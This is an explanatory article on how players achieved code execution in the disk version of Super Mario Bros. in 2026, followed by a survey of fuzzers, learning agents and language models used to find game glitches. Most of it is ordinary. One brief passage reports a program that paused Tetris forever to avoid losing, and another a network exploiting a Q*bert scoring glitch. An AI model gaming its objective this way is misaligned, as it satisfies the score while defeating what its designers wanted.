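The game has six slots for enemies and other objects. Most enemies take up one slot, but Bowser and the long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs, are large enough to need two. When either appears, the game puts the first half in a free slot and calls DuplicateEnemyObj to find a place for the second. The routine searches a list of bytes that show which slots are in use until it finds a zero, which means a free slot. There it writes 80 (in base sixteen) plus the number of the slot that holds the first half. It never checks whether it has passed the end of the list.

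If only one slot is free, the first half fills it and the routine continues into whatever comes next in memory:

| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| $0F–$14 | Whether each of the six slots is in use |
| $15 | Unused |
| $16–$1B | Which kind of enemy is in each slot |
| $1C | Unused |
| $1D | What Mario is doing, such as standing or climbing |

The first time this happens, the routine harmlessly writes to $15. The second time, $15 is no longer zero, so the routine moves on to the enemy numbers. The green Koopa, a turtle, is enemy number 0, so if one is on screen, the routine treats its number as a free slot and changes it to, say, 84. No enemy has that number, but the game still looks it up in a table of routines, reads past the end of the table, and sends the processor to $0747, in RAM.

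### From crash to credits in four days

threecreepio worked out how to use the jump. The address $0747 holds a timer that starts when Mario takes damage. The next two bytes are zero, and after them come the buttons on the two controllers, at $074A and $074B, followed by another zero.

The timer is normally zero too. The processor reads a zero as BRK, an instruction that triggers an interrupt and then skips a byte. It therefore runs the bytes at $0747 and $0749, then reaches $074B, which stores the second controller's input. If the player holds B and Select on that controller, the byte is 60, which means "return", and the game continues normally.

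This gives Mario time to get hurt, which changes the timer to FE, the first byte of a three-byte instruction. The two zeros are its other bytes, so the next instruction begins at $074A, where the player can form it with both controllers. The bytes 6C 8D 00 mean "jump to the address stored at $008D", where the game keeps the horizontal positions of Mario's two fireballs. The player has already fired them so that these positions are 81 and AA. The processor jumps to $AA81, in the routine that handles the axe at the end of Bowser's bridge, and the routine sets OperMode to 2, for victory.

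The team submitted a full TAS on April 1, four days after Simplistic6502 saw the clip. The Gold Split soon reported that the runner Niftski had done the trick in a complete run and beaten his own record by more than 12 seconds, although GamesRadar+ had thought it was probably far too difficult for a person to do in real time. A later TAS, *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026), is 19.25 seconds faster than the best TAS without code execution. According to its notes, 8-4 is still the only place in the game where anyone knows how to run code.

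### Two predictions

The notes to the April 2025 run also cover other games built on the *Super Mario Bros.* program, including *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, a 1986 version that a Japanese broadcaster made to promote a radio show. Its 8-4 is nearly identical to the one in *The Lost Levels*, so alexyweb and colleagues expected the exploit to work in the promotional version, with enemy number 83 in place of 84.

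They were right. In *FDS All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros. "game end glitch" in 05:09.690* (December 2025), 8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues finished the game this way. The level is a maze that repeats if Mario takes the wrong path, and they take the wrong path on purpose to reach the same firebar twice. By the time they reach it again, a squid, two piranha plants, two winged Koopas and a power-up fill all six slots. Mario shoots the Koopa in slot 3, which frees the slot for the first half of the firebar and produces the 83. He stomps on the other Koopa, which loses its wings and becomes enemy number 0. After that, the method is almost the same as in *The Lost Levels*.

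*Super Mario Bros.* has the same faulty routine as its sequel, alexyweb and colleagues wrote, but "no level layouts exist that allow a glitched enemy ID to spawn." Even if one did, the cartridge version would probably crash, because BRK sends it into an endless loop. A writer for The Gold Split also thought the exploit was unlikely to work in other Mario games, because it depended on the sequel's memory and levels, but hesitated to be definite.

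### Dead ends in the Minus World

threecreepio, one of the people behind the April notes, started checking anyway. In the write-up of the run that came out of this, threecreepio recalls being confident that code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* was "of course not possible", but thinking it was a good time to make sure.

The disk version looked more promising than the cartridge. BRK doesn't crash it, and in its Minus World, the glitched level beyond the wall in 1-2, the game reads part of its own program as a list of enemies. The result includes many Bowsers, some of them surrounded by Koopas, and the exploit needs both.

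On March 30, before the team had submitted the run of *The Lost Levels*, threecreepio and AndrewG discussed a vine glitch that shifts the list of enemies in underwater levels. The glitch did not help in the Minus World. From April to October, threecreepio kept giving up and coming back, trying every combination of enemies that the game would produce, with and without the vine glitch, from the middle of the level, and with pauses in Mario's movement.

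Water caused most of the trouble because the game skips much of the code for enemies in underwater levels. Mario can't stomp on enemies there, and they don't turn around when they collide. The Koopas never appeared when they were needed, and the later Bowsers were too far away to reach before time ran out.

At the end of the year, threecreepio asked other players for help, and on Christmas Day started a chat with Lain, Simplistic6502 and Kosmic. The newcomers weren't hopeful. Simplistic6502 was convinced for a while that code execution was impossible, and Kosmic was planning to explain in a video how close the game came to allowing it.

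threecreepio and Kosmic found the answer while reviewing the failures again. The level's only Goomba, a small walking enemy, would fill the last slot they needed if it could walk to the right. threecreepio remembered that Goombas turn into Buzzy Beetles once the player has beaten the game. A Buzzy Beetle faces Mario when it lands, and this one starts high in the air. If Mario stays to its right, it lands, turns and walks over to Bowser. The player can quickly beat the game beforehand by finishing the Minus World.

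### An instruction made from a squid

The team still had no green Koopa. Without one, there would be no zero among the enemy numbers, and the second overflow would stop at the unused byte $1C. They would need a third overflow to get further, but they had no Bowsers left.

Unlike with the firebar, when the game creates Bowser's second half, it also stores its enemy type. On the first overflow, this second half goes into a nonexistent seventh slot, so the game writes the in-use flag to $15 and Bowser's enemy number to $1C. One Bowser therefore fills both unused bytes, and the second overflow can write to $1D, which records what Mario is doing.

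That byte is 0 when Mario is on the ground, so the overflow replaces it. JumpEngine doubles it, as it does OperMode, and uses the result to pick a routine from a table with four entries, for the values 0 to 3. Doubling 80, 81, 82 or 83 pushes the top bit out of the byte, so these values select the same four entries and Mario moves normally. But 84 makes JumpEngine read the two bytes just past the end of the table, which form the address $2060.

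Simplistic6502 found this jump to $2060 but assumed it was useless, because there is no ordinary memory there. The graphics chip's eight registers repeat throughout the addresses from $2000 to $3FFF, and what the processor reads from them can depend on what the chip is doing. threecreepio wasn't sure that any emulator was accurate enough to test the jump.

OnehundredthCoin, who had made the cartridge-swap run, was watching Kosmic's livestream when Kosmic said that code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* was extremely close but not possible. He asked for the details. He had recently written a series of accuracy tests for emulator programmers, and one of them checked what the processor reads from register $2004 at every step as the chip draws one line of the picture. After the jump, the processor reads its crucial instruction from $2064, which is another address for the same register.

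While the chip draws one line, it searches for the objects to draw on the next. Register $2004 gives the processor whichever byte the chip is handling in this search. OnehundredthCoin worked out that at the moment of the jump, half of the chip's steps would give the vertical position of the last object in its list, which turned out to be part of a Blooper, a squid whose height the player can control. The processor can't read the next two registers, so it gets the same byte twice more and runs the three copies of the squid's height as one instruction.

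### Twenty candidates and one changed byte

A height is one byte, so there were only 256 possible instructions, and OnehundredthCoin tried them all. His own emulator couldn't run disk games, so he copied the contents of memory from another emulator, set the value by hand, let the processor run, and repeated this for each value. About 20 of the instructions wrote to an address that might be useful.

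On the cartridge, most of these writes would have been useless. But the disk version keeps its program in rewritable memory, so a single stray write can alter the game's code. threecreepio looked up each write in the disassembly to see what it would change.

The value 8F seemed promising. It damages the routine that scrolls the screen, and once the screen has moved 32 pixels, the processor jumps into the bytes that hold the enemies' speeds. threecreepio got the processor to run through RAM to within 20 bytes of the bytes that hold the controller input, but the bytes in between always sent it back or crashed the game.

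Then Simplistic6502 noticed that playing as Luigi moves some of the writes by one byte. The instructions responsible add the value in the processor's X register to the address they write to. When the processor makes the jump, this register holds the number of the current player, 0 for Mario or 1 for Luigi. threecreepio went through the new possibilities and found one that stood out.

This one uses the value 9C. Three of these in a row make an instruction that never appeared in the processor's official documentation. It compares the Y register, which holds 0A here, with 9D, which is one more than the first half of the address $9C9C. It keeps only the bits that are 1 in both:

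- 0A is 00001010
- 9D is 10011101
- The result is 00001000, or 08

With Mario, the processor would write the 08 to $9C9C, the last byte of an instruction, but with Luigi it writes the 08 to $9C9D, the first byte of the next instruction. That instruction, A5 39, normally checks which kind of power-up has appeared. The 08 turns it into an instruction that puts an extra byte on the stack.

When the routine ends, the processor takes the top two bytes from the stack as its return address. Because of the extra byte, it reads the wrong two and jumps to $0F34. The console's RAM appears at several ranges of addresses, so $0F34 is the same location as $0734, 22 bytes before the controller buttons. threecreepio had working code execution 15 minutes after first testing the change.

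### The mushroom in 3-1

The changed byte stays in memory when the player resets the console. Since the player has beaten the game by this point, the title screen also offers a choice of worlds. The player then only has to make a power-up come out of a block.

Only some levels work, because the processor has to run through those 22 bytes first, and the byte 02 freezes it. One of the 22 bytes stores the background type, which is 02 in levels 1-1, 4-1 and 6-1 because they have mountains. In 2-1, a different byte is 02 when the player reaches the first power-up. Level 3-1 has the same problem, but the player can avoid it by stomping on a flying Koopa and kicking its shell into another Koopa, which frees an enemy slot and lets the byte change to 03.

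Once the mushroom has risen out of its block, the processor runs the player's button presses as code. The final payload has 12 instructions, one per frame, which set the world to 8 and OperMode to 2. The game then plays the ending of 8-4. Simplistic6502 wrote the payload, and HappyLee saved two frames by changing the positions of the player and the shell. threecreepio also adapted a set of tools from *The Lost Levels* that gives total control, so a player can load any world or write a new program.

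### What each person knew

Each step removed an obstacle that had looked final:

| Obstacle | What got around it | Who contributed it |
|---|---|---|
| No known way to write past the list of slots | The crash in *The Lost Levels* | LuigiSidekick and Simplistic6502 |
| Normal levels lack the right enemies | The many Bowsers in the disk version's Minus World | threecreepio |
| The Goomba walks the wrong way | The Buzzy Beetle that replaces it after the first ending | threecreepio, while talking with Kosmic |
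| No green Koopa to overwrite | The jump caused by overwriting Mario's state | Simplistic6502 |
| The jump leads to the graphics chip | The squid's height in register $2004 | OnehundredthCoin |
| None of the possible changes is useful | The shift of one byte when Luigi plays | Simplistic6502 |
| Only one byte of the program changes | The power-up routine, which then leads to the buttons | threecreepio |

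Anyone who has finished *Super Mario Bros.* could know about the beetles, but very few people knew what register $2004 returns at each step of a scanline, and they had no reason to connect it with this game until someone found a jump that led to it. OnehundredthCoin heard about the problem only because he was watching the right livestream.

The April 2025 statement that no level in *Super Mario Bros.* could produce an enemy with an invalid number may still be correct if read narrowly. The 2026 route never produces one. It has no green Koopa to overwrite, so the numbers of the six enemies stay valid. The statement also answered a limited question, whether the exploit from *The Lost Levels* would work in other games.

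People were wrong to conclude that there was no other way to run code. An invalid enemy number is useful because the game uses it to pick a routine. The game also picks a routine using Mario's state, which is stored two bytes after the last enemy number, and anyone could have seen this in the disassembly. The later verdicts had a similar flaw. The Goomba couldn't turn around, but this was true only before the player had beaten the game, and the finding that none of the known writes led to the buttons applied only to Mario. In each case, people tested one set of conditions carefully and then didn't consider changing them.

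These people were also among the best-informed on the subject, and they had a strong reason to want the opposite answer. A TASVideos commenter's list of falsehoods that speedrunners believe included the idea that the game "is too well studied to have ACE hiding in it".

threecreepio's account suggests, though, that hardly anyone had checked the disk version seriously, so it would be an exaggeration to say that players had searched for this route for 40 years. The team learned of the overflow in March 2025 and needed about a year to make it work. Players had spent most of the previous decades trying to finish the same levels a few frames faster, which would never have led them to a Buzzy Beetle in the Minus World.

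### Slower, unreliable and only on disk

The new route doesn't save any time. HotHardware puts it at 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 30 seconds behind the human record for ordinary play. Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario Bros. (Any%)* gives that record as 4:54.365, set by LeKukie on June 3, 2026, which would make the gap closer to 20 seconds. According to Kotaku, Kosmic said the discovery was mostly about solving the problem and showing that it could be done.

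One member of TASVideos voted "meh" on the run because it was neither the fastest way to finish the game nor the first to run code in it. The member thought it arbitrary to make an exception for cartridge swapping. HappyLee replied that speedruns normally ban swapping. The judge accepted the run, but in a class for alternative goals.

The run also doesn't always work on a real console, and the same inputs can fail on a machine where they worked before. The processor and the graphics chip share a clock, but they can line up in four ways, more or less at random, each time the player turns on the console. In one of the four, the processor gets the wrong value from $2004. Other small timing differences add to the uncertainty, and Kosmic's console behaved differently from any that OnehundredthCoin owned. Early models of the graphics chip don't let the processor read $2004 at all. The team has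 played the run back successfully at least three times on Kosmic's console, so it doesn't depend on an emulator error.

This route doesn't work on the cartridge version. Its Minus World is a different level, BRK crashes the game, and the program is in ROM, which the squid's instruction can't change.

Players can run code on the cartridge only if they bring it in from another game. TASVideos (2024) published a run by OnehundredthCoin that does this. When *Super Mario Bros.* starts, it clears most of the RAM but leaves part of the stack unchanged. OnehundredthCoin therefore starts with *Super Mario Bros. 3*, uses rapid button presses to take control within a fraction of a second, and writes a payload into that part of the stack. He also sets the world in which *Super Mario Bros.* will begin, then swaps the cartridges without turning off the console.

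His notes to an earlier version on TASVideos explain the rest. The game starts in a glitched world called N. In most castles, Bowser is another enemy in disguise, which Mario can reveal by killing him with fireballs. In World N, this produces an invalid object that changes another of the game's mode bytes to 4. JumpEngine then sends the processor into open bus, where it runs the leftover byte 53. This instruction shifts the bits of a byte that records the buttons one place to the right, and the result serves as the next instruction. If that instruction is 40, the processor goes to the payload in the stack, which moves Mario to the end of 8-4.

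At first this worked only in the emulator. OnehundredthCoin had the player hold B, which gives the byte 40, and the emulator left it unshifted. A real console shifts it to 20, a different instruction, so the game crashed. He changed the input to give 80, which the console shifts to 40, and the run worked.

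## What automatic search has found in the same games

The squid's height could take only 256 values, so OnehundredthCoin could try them all. People had already done the hard part, which was finding out that this byte mattered. A program that searches a whole game on its own starts without that information and can't try everything, so it needs a way to tell which attempts are worth building on.

### Keeping whatever is new

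A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches what happens. Software companies use fuzzers mainly to find crashes and security holes, but the people who build them often try them on old games first. In a game, a fuzzer works roughly like this:

1. It picks a state that it reached earlier and saved.
2. It changes some of the inputs that led there, or adds random ones at the end.
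3. It runs the game with those inputs.
4. If the game does something new, it saves the result, and then it starts again.

Random button presses almost never finish a level in one attempt. But a fuzzer only has to get slightly further than before, because it can start the next attempt from there.

Most fuzzers use code coverage, which means they keep an input if it makes the program run code that no earlier input reached. *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small maze program to show why this works badly for games. The program has one piece of code for each direction of movement and one for hitting a wall. After a few attempts the fuzzer has run nearly all of this code, and from then on it gets the same feedback whether the player is at the entrance or one step from the goal. *Super Mario Bros.* has the same problem, because the routines that move Mario at the start of a level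 also move him at the end.

Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues offered a remedy in *Ijon* (2020). A person who understands the program adds annotations, which are extra lines of code that tell the fuzzer what to watch. In the maze, a single line that reports the player's coordinates makes every square count as new. Other annotations reward a number for going up, which suits a game where Mario mostly has to go right. With such hints their fuzzer, IJON, could finish levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

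### Nyx-Net and level 2-1

A year later some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with a faster tool. Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues (2021) had built *Nyx-Net* to test network software, which often has to exchange a long series of messages before anything interesting happens. To vary the last 20 of 120 messages, the fuzzer replays the first 100 once, rather than on every attempt. It then takes a snapshot of the whole machine and tries many different endings from there, as TAS authors do with savestates.

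The researchers compared three versions. One always starts from the beginning of the level. The "balanced" version usually takes its snapshot at a random point, with a preference for the second half of the input. The "aggressive" version starts at the very end and moves the snapshot one step earlier whenever 50 attempts produce nothing new. Each version had three runs at each of 31 levels, every level in the game except the last. These are some of the median times, in hours, minutes and seconds:

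| Level | IJON | Nyx-Net from the start | Nyx-Net, balanced | Nyx-Net, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 0:46:35 | 0:17:53 | 0:07:36 | 0:04:21 |
| 2-1 | Never | 11:21:19 (one run of three) | 3:12:49 (one run of three) | Never |
| 2-3 | 1:47:13 | 0:34:42 | 0:08:27 | 0:03:36 |
| 4-2 | 0:22:42 | 0:22:23 | 0:13:50 | 0:12:19 |
| 8-1 | 11:10:34 (two runs of three) | 3:57:19 | 1:24:57 | 0:49:27 |

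On average, the aggressive version was 11 times as fast as IJON. The researchers also ran Nyx-Net on 52 processor cores at once. This allowed tens of thousands of attempts per second, partly because the fuzzer doesn't have to draw the picture or wait for the next frame. Nyx-Net then solved level 1-1 in less than the 26 seconds a perfect player needs to finish it.

IJON never finished level 2-1, and its makers thought the level might be impossible. People finish it all the time, so it can only have been impossible for the fuzzer as configured. Schumilo and colleagues don't explain why the level is so hard, but Nyx-Net solved it with a wall jump, so the obstacle was probably a wall or pit that an ordinary jump couldn't clear.

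The Nyx-Net paper says the fuzzer does this "routinely", but it did so in only two of its nine runs at the level. The aggressive version, the fastest on most other levels, never did, but each version had only three runs, so that could easily be chance.

Players already knew about the wall jump, which was on TASVideos' list of tricks for the game. But nobody had programmed it into the fuzzer, Nyx-Net, which found the trick because it was a way to get further.

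### A language model writes the hints

Writing annotations takes time and some knowledge of the game. Vadayath and colleagues therefore pasted the source code of the IJON version of *Super Mario Bros.* into a prompt for gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and asked it to write annotations that would help a fuzzer finish levels. In three eight-hour trials on each of 28 levels, they compared these annotations with the ones IJON's makers had written.

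The fuzzer solved the same 18 levels with both sets of annotations, and 2-1 was not among them. Averaged over those levels, it took 4% less time with the model's hints, which is practically a tie. The difference varied a lot by level. With the model's hints, the fuzzer needed about a third as long for 3-2 but more than four times as long for 5-1.

The researchers then tested annotations on known bugs in real software, with less encouraging results. Compared with an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer, the annotated one triggered 16 bugs sooner and 18 later. Annotations by human experts did no better, so the model wasn't the cause. The annotations made the fuzzer focus on one part of a program at the expense of the rest. In one case, the fuzzer triggered the bug after reaching the faulty code about 4 million times, but it kept returning there and had reached it almost 64 million times by the end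 of the day.

A glitch hunter would have the same problem. Hints that lead toward the flagpole help a fuzzer finish the level, but they don't make it save an odd state that brings Mario no closer.

### From Mario to *Metroid*

Nyx-Net played each level separately. The fuzzer built by Antithesis, a software testing company, plays *Super Mario Bros.* from beginning to end in about 45 minutes on a workstation processor from 2018. The engineers gave it only the memory locations of Mario's two coordinates and the current level number.

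The fuzzer also reached the Minus World, although random presses rarely produce the wall clip that leads there. The hints probably helped, because once Mario enters the pipe behind the wall, the game stores a level number that is new to the fuzzer. This counts as a discovery, and the fuzzer continues from it. The hints would not have helped in this way with a glitch that left the coordinates and level number looking normal.

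The company's engineers have also written about the games in which the fuzzer got stuck, including *Castlevania* (1986). Antithesis divided each stage into squares 32 pixels wide and had the fuzzer save one state for each square. This worked for five stages. In the sixth, the fuzzer could not get past three crushers that slam down one after another, although the engineers reckoned that a five-year-old could.

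The fuzzer often saved a state in which the hero stood under a falling crusher. He was still at full health, so the state looked fine, but he would die no matter which buttons the fuzzer pressed next. All further attempts from that square started from this hopeless position. The engineers first made the squares smaller, so that some lay entirely in the safe gaps between crushers. They couldn't shrink the squares much further, because then almost any movement would have counted as new. They finally had the fuzzer track the positions of the three crushers as well, and it went on to beat the game.

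*Metroid* (1986) has red doors that open only after five missile hits. Antithesis found that the fuzzer collected missiles but had always used them up by the time it reached an important door, because its random button presses eventually fired them. The engineers changed the fuzzer so that when two states had Samus in the same place, it kept the one with more missiles. It then got through the door almost at once. With similar preferences for states where Samus had more health and the bosses had less, it finished the game.

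The search found many glitches. Even before the change, it could glitch past the red door without opening it. It chained bomb jumps to break the intended sequence in one boss's lair, as players do in *Metroid Prime*, and it passed through walls into rooms that aren't on the map. In one run it guessed a password that starts the game with powerful equipment, and the engineers discarded that run because they considered it cheating.

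Antithesis doesn't report that any of these tricks was new to players. Its engineers were using the fuzzer to try to finish the games, and they only needed it to find glitches often enough to show that it was exploring well.

### Players that learn

In these experiments, a person or a language model chose what the fuzzer should watch. Murphy's 2013 paper on *Super Mario Bros.* describes a program that makes this choice automatically. It studies a recording of someone playing and looks for bytes in memory that tend to go up, such as the level number or Mario's position. Then it tries short stretches of input in an emulator and keeps the ones that raise the same bytes. The program is real and plays the first level well, but Murphy published the paper on April 1 at a conference for spoof research, and *Level 1 of Super Mario Bros. is easy with lexicographic orderings* considers whether it was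 an elaborate joke. In *Tetris*, the program stacked the blocks badly and then paused the game forever, just before it would have lost.

The best-known glitch found by a machine is in *Q\*bert*, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy. They made many slightly different copies of a network, let each copy play, and adjusted the network toward the copies that scored best. One trained network finished the first level of *Q\*bert* and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The game made the platforms blink and kept adding points, up to nearly a million, instead of moving on to the next level. The trick didn't work every time, and the researchers couldn't say why it worked.

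The Atari version was about 35 years old, and nobody seems to have reported this glitch before. Unlike the wall jump and the Minus World, this hidden way to score was first found by a machine. A person who has just finished a level has little reason to keep hopping around, but this kind of search was unusually well suited to finding the glitch because the training rewarded only points, and the glitch gave an enormous number of them.

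A program can also find a new glitch without learning anything. In *fuzz testing for finding glitches*, an old thread on TASVideos, IdeaMagnate describes feeding random button presses into the Sega game *Pulseman*. Very soon the hero jumped through a sloping surface, which IdeaMagnate hadn't thought possible. IdeaMagnate then built a simple fuzzer into an emulator, with a set probability for each button. It found half of a movement glitch that players already knew and a new glitch that lets the hero jump about 16 pixels higher than normal. The higher jump isn't itself a route to the ending, but human glitch hunters often start from oddities like this.

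### Why rediscovery is easier

Cook and colleagues wanted to see how well AI methods might work for speedrunning, so they had a program search for a trick in a practice version of *Celeste*. The trick, which players call a spike jump, is possible because spikes kill the player only if she is moving toward them. She can jump up through a row of spikes from below, briefly touch the floor to restore her air dash, and jump away again.

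The program generated random TAS files, with inputs on every fifth frame to keep the search small. It played each file from the same starting point and scored the result. It found the spike jump after a short series of runs.

Cook and colleagues warn that this is not glitch hunting, because they had picked a spot where they knew a trick existed and reset the game to that spot for every attempt. To make the program find a different way across, they would first have to stop it from finding the spike jump again. This is hard because a player can perform the same trick with different timing or with useless button presses, and a program that compares inputs would treat each version as different.

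To get around this, they suggest that the program accept only attempts faster than the known trick, or work on a situation that nobody knows how to beat. Runners took the second approach when they spent years on the *Wind Waker* barrier. Competitions have a similar problem, because counting how many known glitches a program can find may reveal little about whether it could find a completely new kind.

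Researchers also tend to give their programs fewer inputs than a speedrunner has. A long-running Mario competition let programs choose buttons only 25 times a second, which is too seldom for tricks that must be timed to a single frame at 60 frames a second. In *Resident Evil 7*, runners repeatedly open the graphics menu to change the frame rate, and Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing program that could change the settings. Antithesis considered letting its fuzzer swap cartridges but expected most such inputs to do harm and waste time. Leaving swaps out is reasonable for a program meant to finish *Castlevania*, but it rules out the only known way to run code in the cartridge version of *Super Mario Bros.* Similarly, allowing only one input per frame rules out the 0.78-second run of *Super Mario Bros. 3*.

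### Reading the code instead

Language models can also look for faults in a game's code without playing it. For most old games this used to be impractical, because fans needed years to reconstruct the source code. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI now reconstructs it easily. The task suits AI models because they can check their own work by compiling the reconstructed code and comparing it with the original game, then correcting it until the two match.

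The change was so abrupt that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists followed each other's reconstruction projects, announced in October 2026 that it was closing. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that the site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the hobby and complained that "bad actors" were abusing the projects. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) adds that the site took down its public index but will keep records of existing projects. McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026) reports that some other groups have given up altogether.

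This could both help and hurt glitch hunting. Hunters will soon be able to read the code of many games that nobody had thought worth years of work. But fewer people will now get to know a game extremely well by spending years reconstructing it.

The programmer Glenn Fiedler wrote several libraries that games use to send data over the internet. They were more than ten years old, hundreds of released games contained them, and Fiedler thought they were secure. In July 2026, GamesBeat's *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* reported that Fiedler, until then a fierce critic of AI, had given Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a simple request to look for bugs in them. The model found serious faults in four libraries. Some of the faults would have let an attacker remotely crash a player's game or a server. Fiedler spent two weeks and about $5,000 fixing them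 with the model's help, and now urges everyone who writes such code to run the same check.

Many of these faults were overflows of the same kind as the one in *The Lost Levels*. But a network library is much easier to attack than a console game. Anyone can send it any bytes, so if it fails to check a length, an attacker only has to send a wrong length. A player of *The Lost Levels* can send only button presses, which the game handles correctly. The missing check matters only if some series of presses can fill the enemy slots in the right way, and nobody can tell that from the faulty routine alone.

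### No known code execution by machine alone

No published route to code execution in a console game appears to have been developed by a machine alone. Tools such as emulator scripts and, in IgorOliveira66X's case, ChatGPT's explanations have helped with parts of such routes, but in the documented cases people noticed the fault and worked out how to use it.

AI doesn't seem to have been the first to find any console glitch reported in the news in 2026, either. *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways* (Kotzer, 2026) describes a rush of new tricks after the remake appeared, with speedrunners doing the hunting. AI may have contributed more to some finds than their finders admit. Fiedler suspects that many game programmers keep quiet about using AI because players and developers dislike it so much, and glitch hunters could have the same motive.

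The 2026 route through the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* is a useful test case because each step is known. A fuzzer with Antithesis's hints would probably have failed at an early step. The route requires the player to beat the game first, but Mario then starts again in 1-1 and passes only through levels and positions the fuzzer has already visited. Nothing would cause it to save these states, or the ones reached by playing as Luigi.

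The last step would be even harder. The payload has 12 instructions, one per frame. If each required just one exact byte from the controllers, random presses would produce the right 12 bytes about once in 8 × 10^28 attempts. At 50,000 attempts a second, roughly the rate Nyx-Net reached on 52 cores, that would take about 5 × 10^16 years. Other payloads would also work, so the real odds are better. But an incomplete payload usually just crashes the game, which gives the fuzzer nothing to build on. By contrast, a fuzzer can approach the ending of *Super Mario Bros.* step by step, since Antithesis describes it as a small plot of land at the end of a mostly linear world.

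In between, however, a fuzzer could have saved people a lot of work. If someone had started it from a game the player had already beaten, a fuzzer that saved every new arrangement of the six enemy slots could have worked through the Minus World's enemies much faster than threecreepio did. It could also have flagged any moment when the processor began to run bytes outside the game's program. Security testers treat a crash as a finding in itself, and a person then works out what an attacker could do with it.

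An agent like the one that played *Q\*bert* would have had less feedback to guide it to this route. The route earns no extra points along the way and takes longer than ordinary play, so the first steps would not have improved the agent's score or time.

A language model with the disassembly would have had the best chance of finding where to begin, because models quickly find mistakes like the missing checks in DuplicateEnemyObj and JumpEngine. A model might also have supplied the facts about the graphics chip, the Buzzy Beetles and the undocumented instructions that several people had to combine in the actual search. But it would still have had to run the game to test whether any sequence of button presses could use them.

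The methods could therefore work well together. A model could read the code, pick a state worth reaching and write the annotations, and a fuzzer could then search for the inputs. *AIJon* already combines most of these steps, although it takes its list of promising code locations from other tools. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to find code execution in a console game this way, so the lack of machine-found routes may mean only that few people have tried.

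## Estimating how many routes remain unfound

The dates of past finds give a rough idea of how long a route can stay hidden. For code execution, the waits have been long:

| Game | Released | First code execution | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario World* | 1990 | By 2013 | At most 23 years |
| *Yoshi's Island* | 1995 | Date uncertain | Unknown |
| *Super Mario Bros. 3* | 1988 | By 2016 | At most 28 years |
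| *Ocarina of Time* | 1998 | 2019 | 21 years |
| *The Lost Levels* | 1986 | 2025 | 39 years |
| *Super Mario Bros.* (disk version) | 1986 | 2026 | 40 years |

The date for *Super Mario World* is the year of Masterjun's P-Switch run, and the date for *Super Mario Bros. 3* is the year of a public demonstration. Either discovery may have come earlier, which would make the true wait shorter.

The five dated waits average about 30 years, but this average is misleading because a game enters the table only after somebody succeeds. The cartridge version of *Super Mario Bros.* has no row, since nobody has run code in it with the controllers alone. Its wait is already 41 years and may never end. In 2020 the table would have had only three dated rows, averaging 24 years. The average has risen since then because games with longer waits have been added.

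Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, so they count the time every patient has survived so far. For games, five finds in 151 years of waiting is a rate of one per 30 years. Including 100 games from 1990 in which nobody has ever run code would add 3,600 years without a find and lower the rate to one per 750 years. That figure is no better, though, because years of waiting are a poor measure of how much people searched, and hardly anyone has looked for code execution in most old games.

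The dates in the table point the same way. The finds all fall between 2013 and 2026, and the two oldest games came last. They seem to depend less on a game's age than on when people had the tools and the wish to look for code execution. The rows aren't independent either, since the crash in *The Lost Levels* started the search in *Super Mario Bros.*

### Counting what turns up only once

Ecologists estimate how many insect species they haven't caught by counting the ones they have caught only once. They have probably missed many if half the species in their traps appear just once, and few if nearly all appear many times.

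Suppose players send in 200 reports of glitches in some game, and the reports describe 60 distinct glitches. Thirty of these appear in one report each and ten appear in two. The other 20 glitches account for the remaining 150 reports. Two standard formulas use these numbers:

- Good–Turing: the chance that the next report describes a new glitch is about 30/200, or 15%.
- Chao: the total number of glitches is at least 60 + 30²/(2 × 10) = 105.

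The Good–Turing formula, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while working on the Enigma codes, has a simple justification. A report picked at random from the 200 has a 15% chance of being the only report of its glitch, in which case it would have been new to someone who had read the other 199. The next report to arrive will follow 200 reports instead of 199, so its chance of describing a new glitch is also about 15%.

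Chao's formula estimates the number of missing glitches from the number of rare ones. If every glitch turned up λ times on average in 200 reports, the numbers of glitches seen zero times, once and twice would be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. With 30 seen once and ten seen twice, λ is 2/3, so 45 glitches would be missing. Real glitches vary in difficulty, which can only raise the number missing, so 105 is a lower bound on the total. There is no upper bound, because the game could have another thousand glitches that each turn up once in a billion reports without changing what the 200 reports show.

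In this example, at least 43% of the glitches remain unfound, but only 15% of new reports would describe one of them. If 45 glitches are missing, each has on average about a 1 in 300 chance of appearing in the next report. New discoveries can therefore become rare while a large share of the glitches is still missing.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these formulas to software testing. Each input that a fuzzer tries counts as one insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. Chao's formula gives these estimates of the number of paths AFL could ever find:

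| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,090 | 95 | 42 | About 5,200 |
| 1 week | 973 million | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | 5,408 |

The 24-hour estimate was a sound lower bound, since AFL went on to find nearly 200 more paths than estimated. The 12-hour estimate was about 1,000 higher than the estimate at the end of the week, even though the formula should give a lower bound. This is probably because AFL builds on its earlier finds instead of sampling at random, so a path it has found once soon becomes much easier to reach again.

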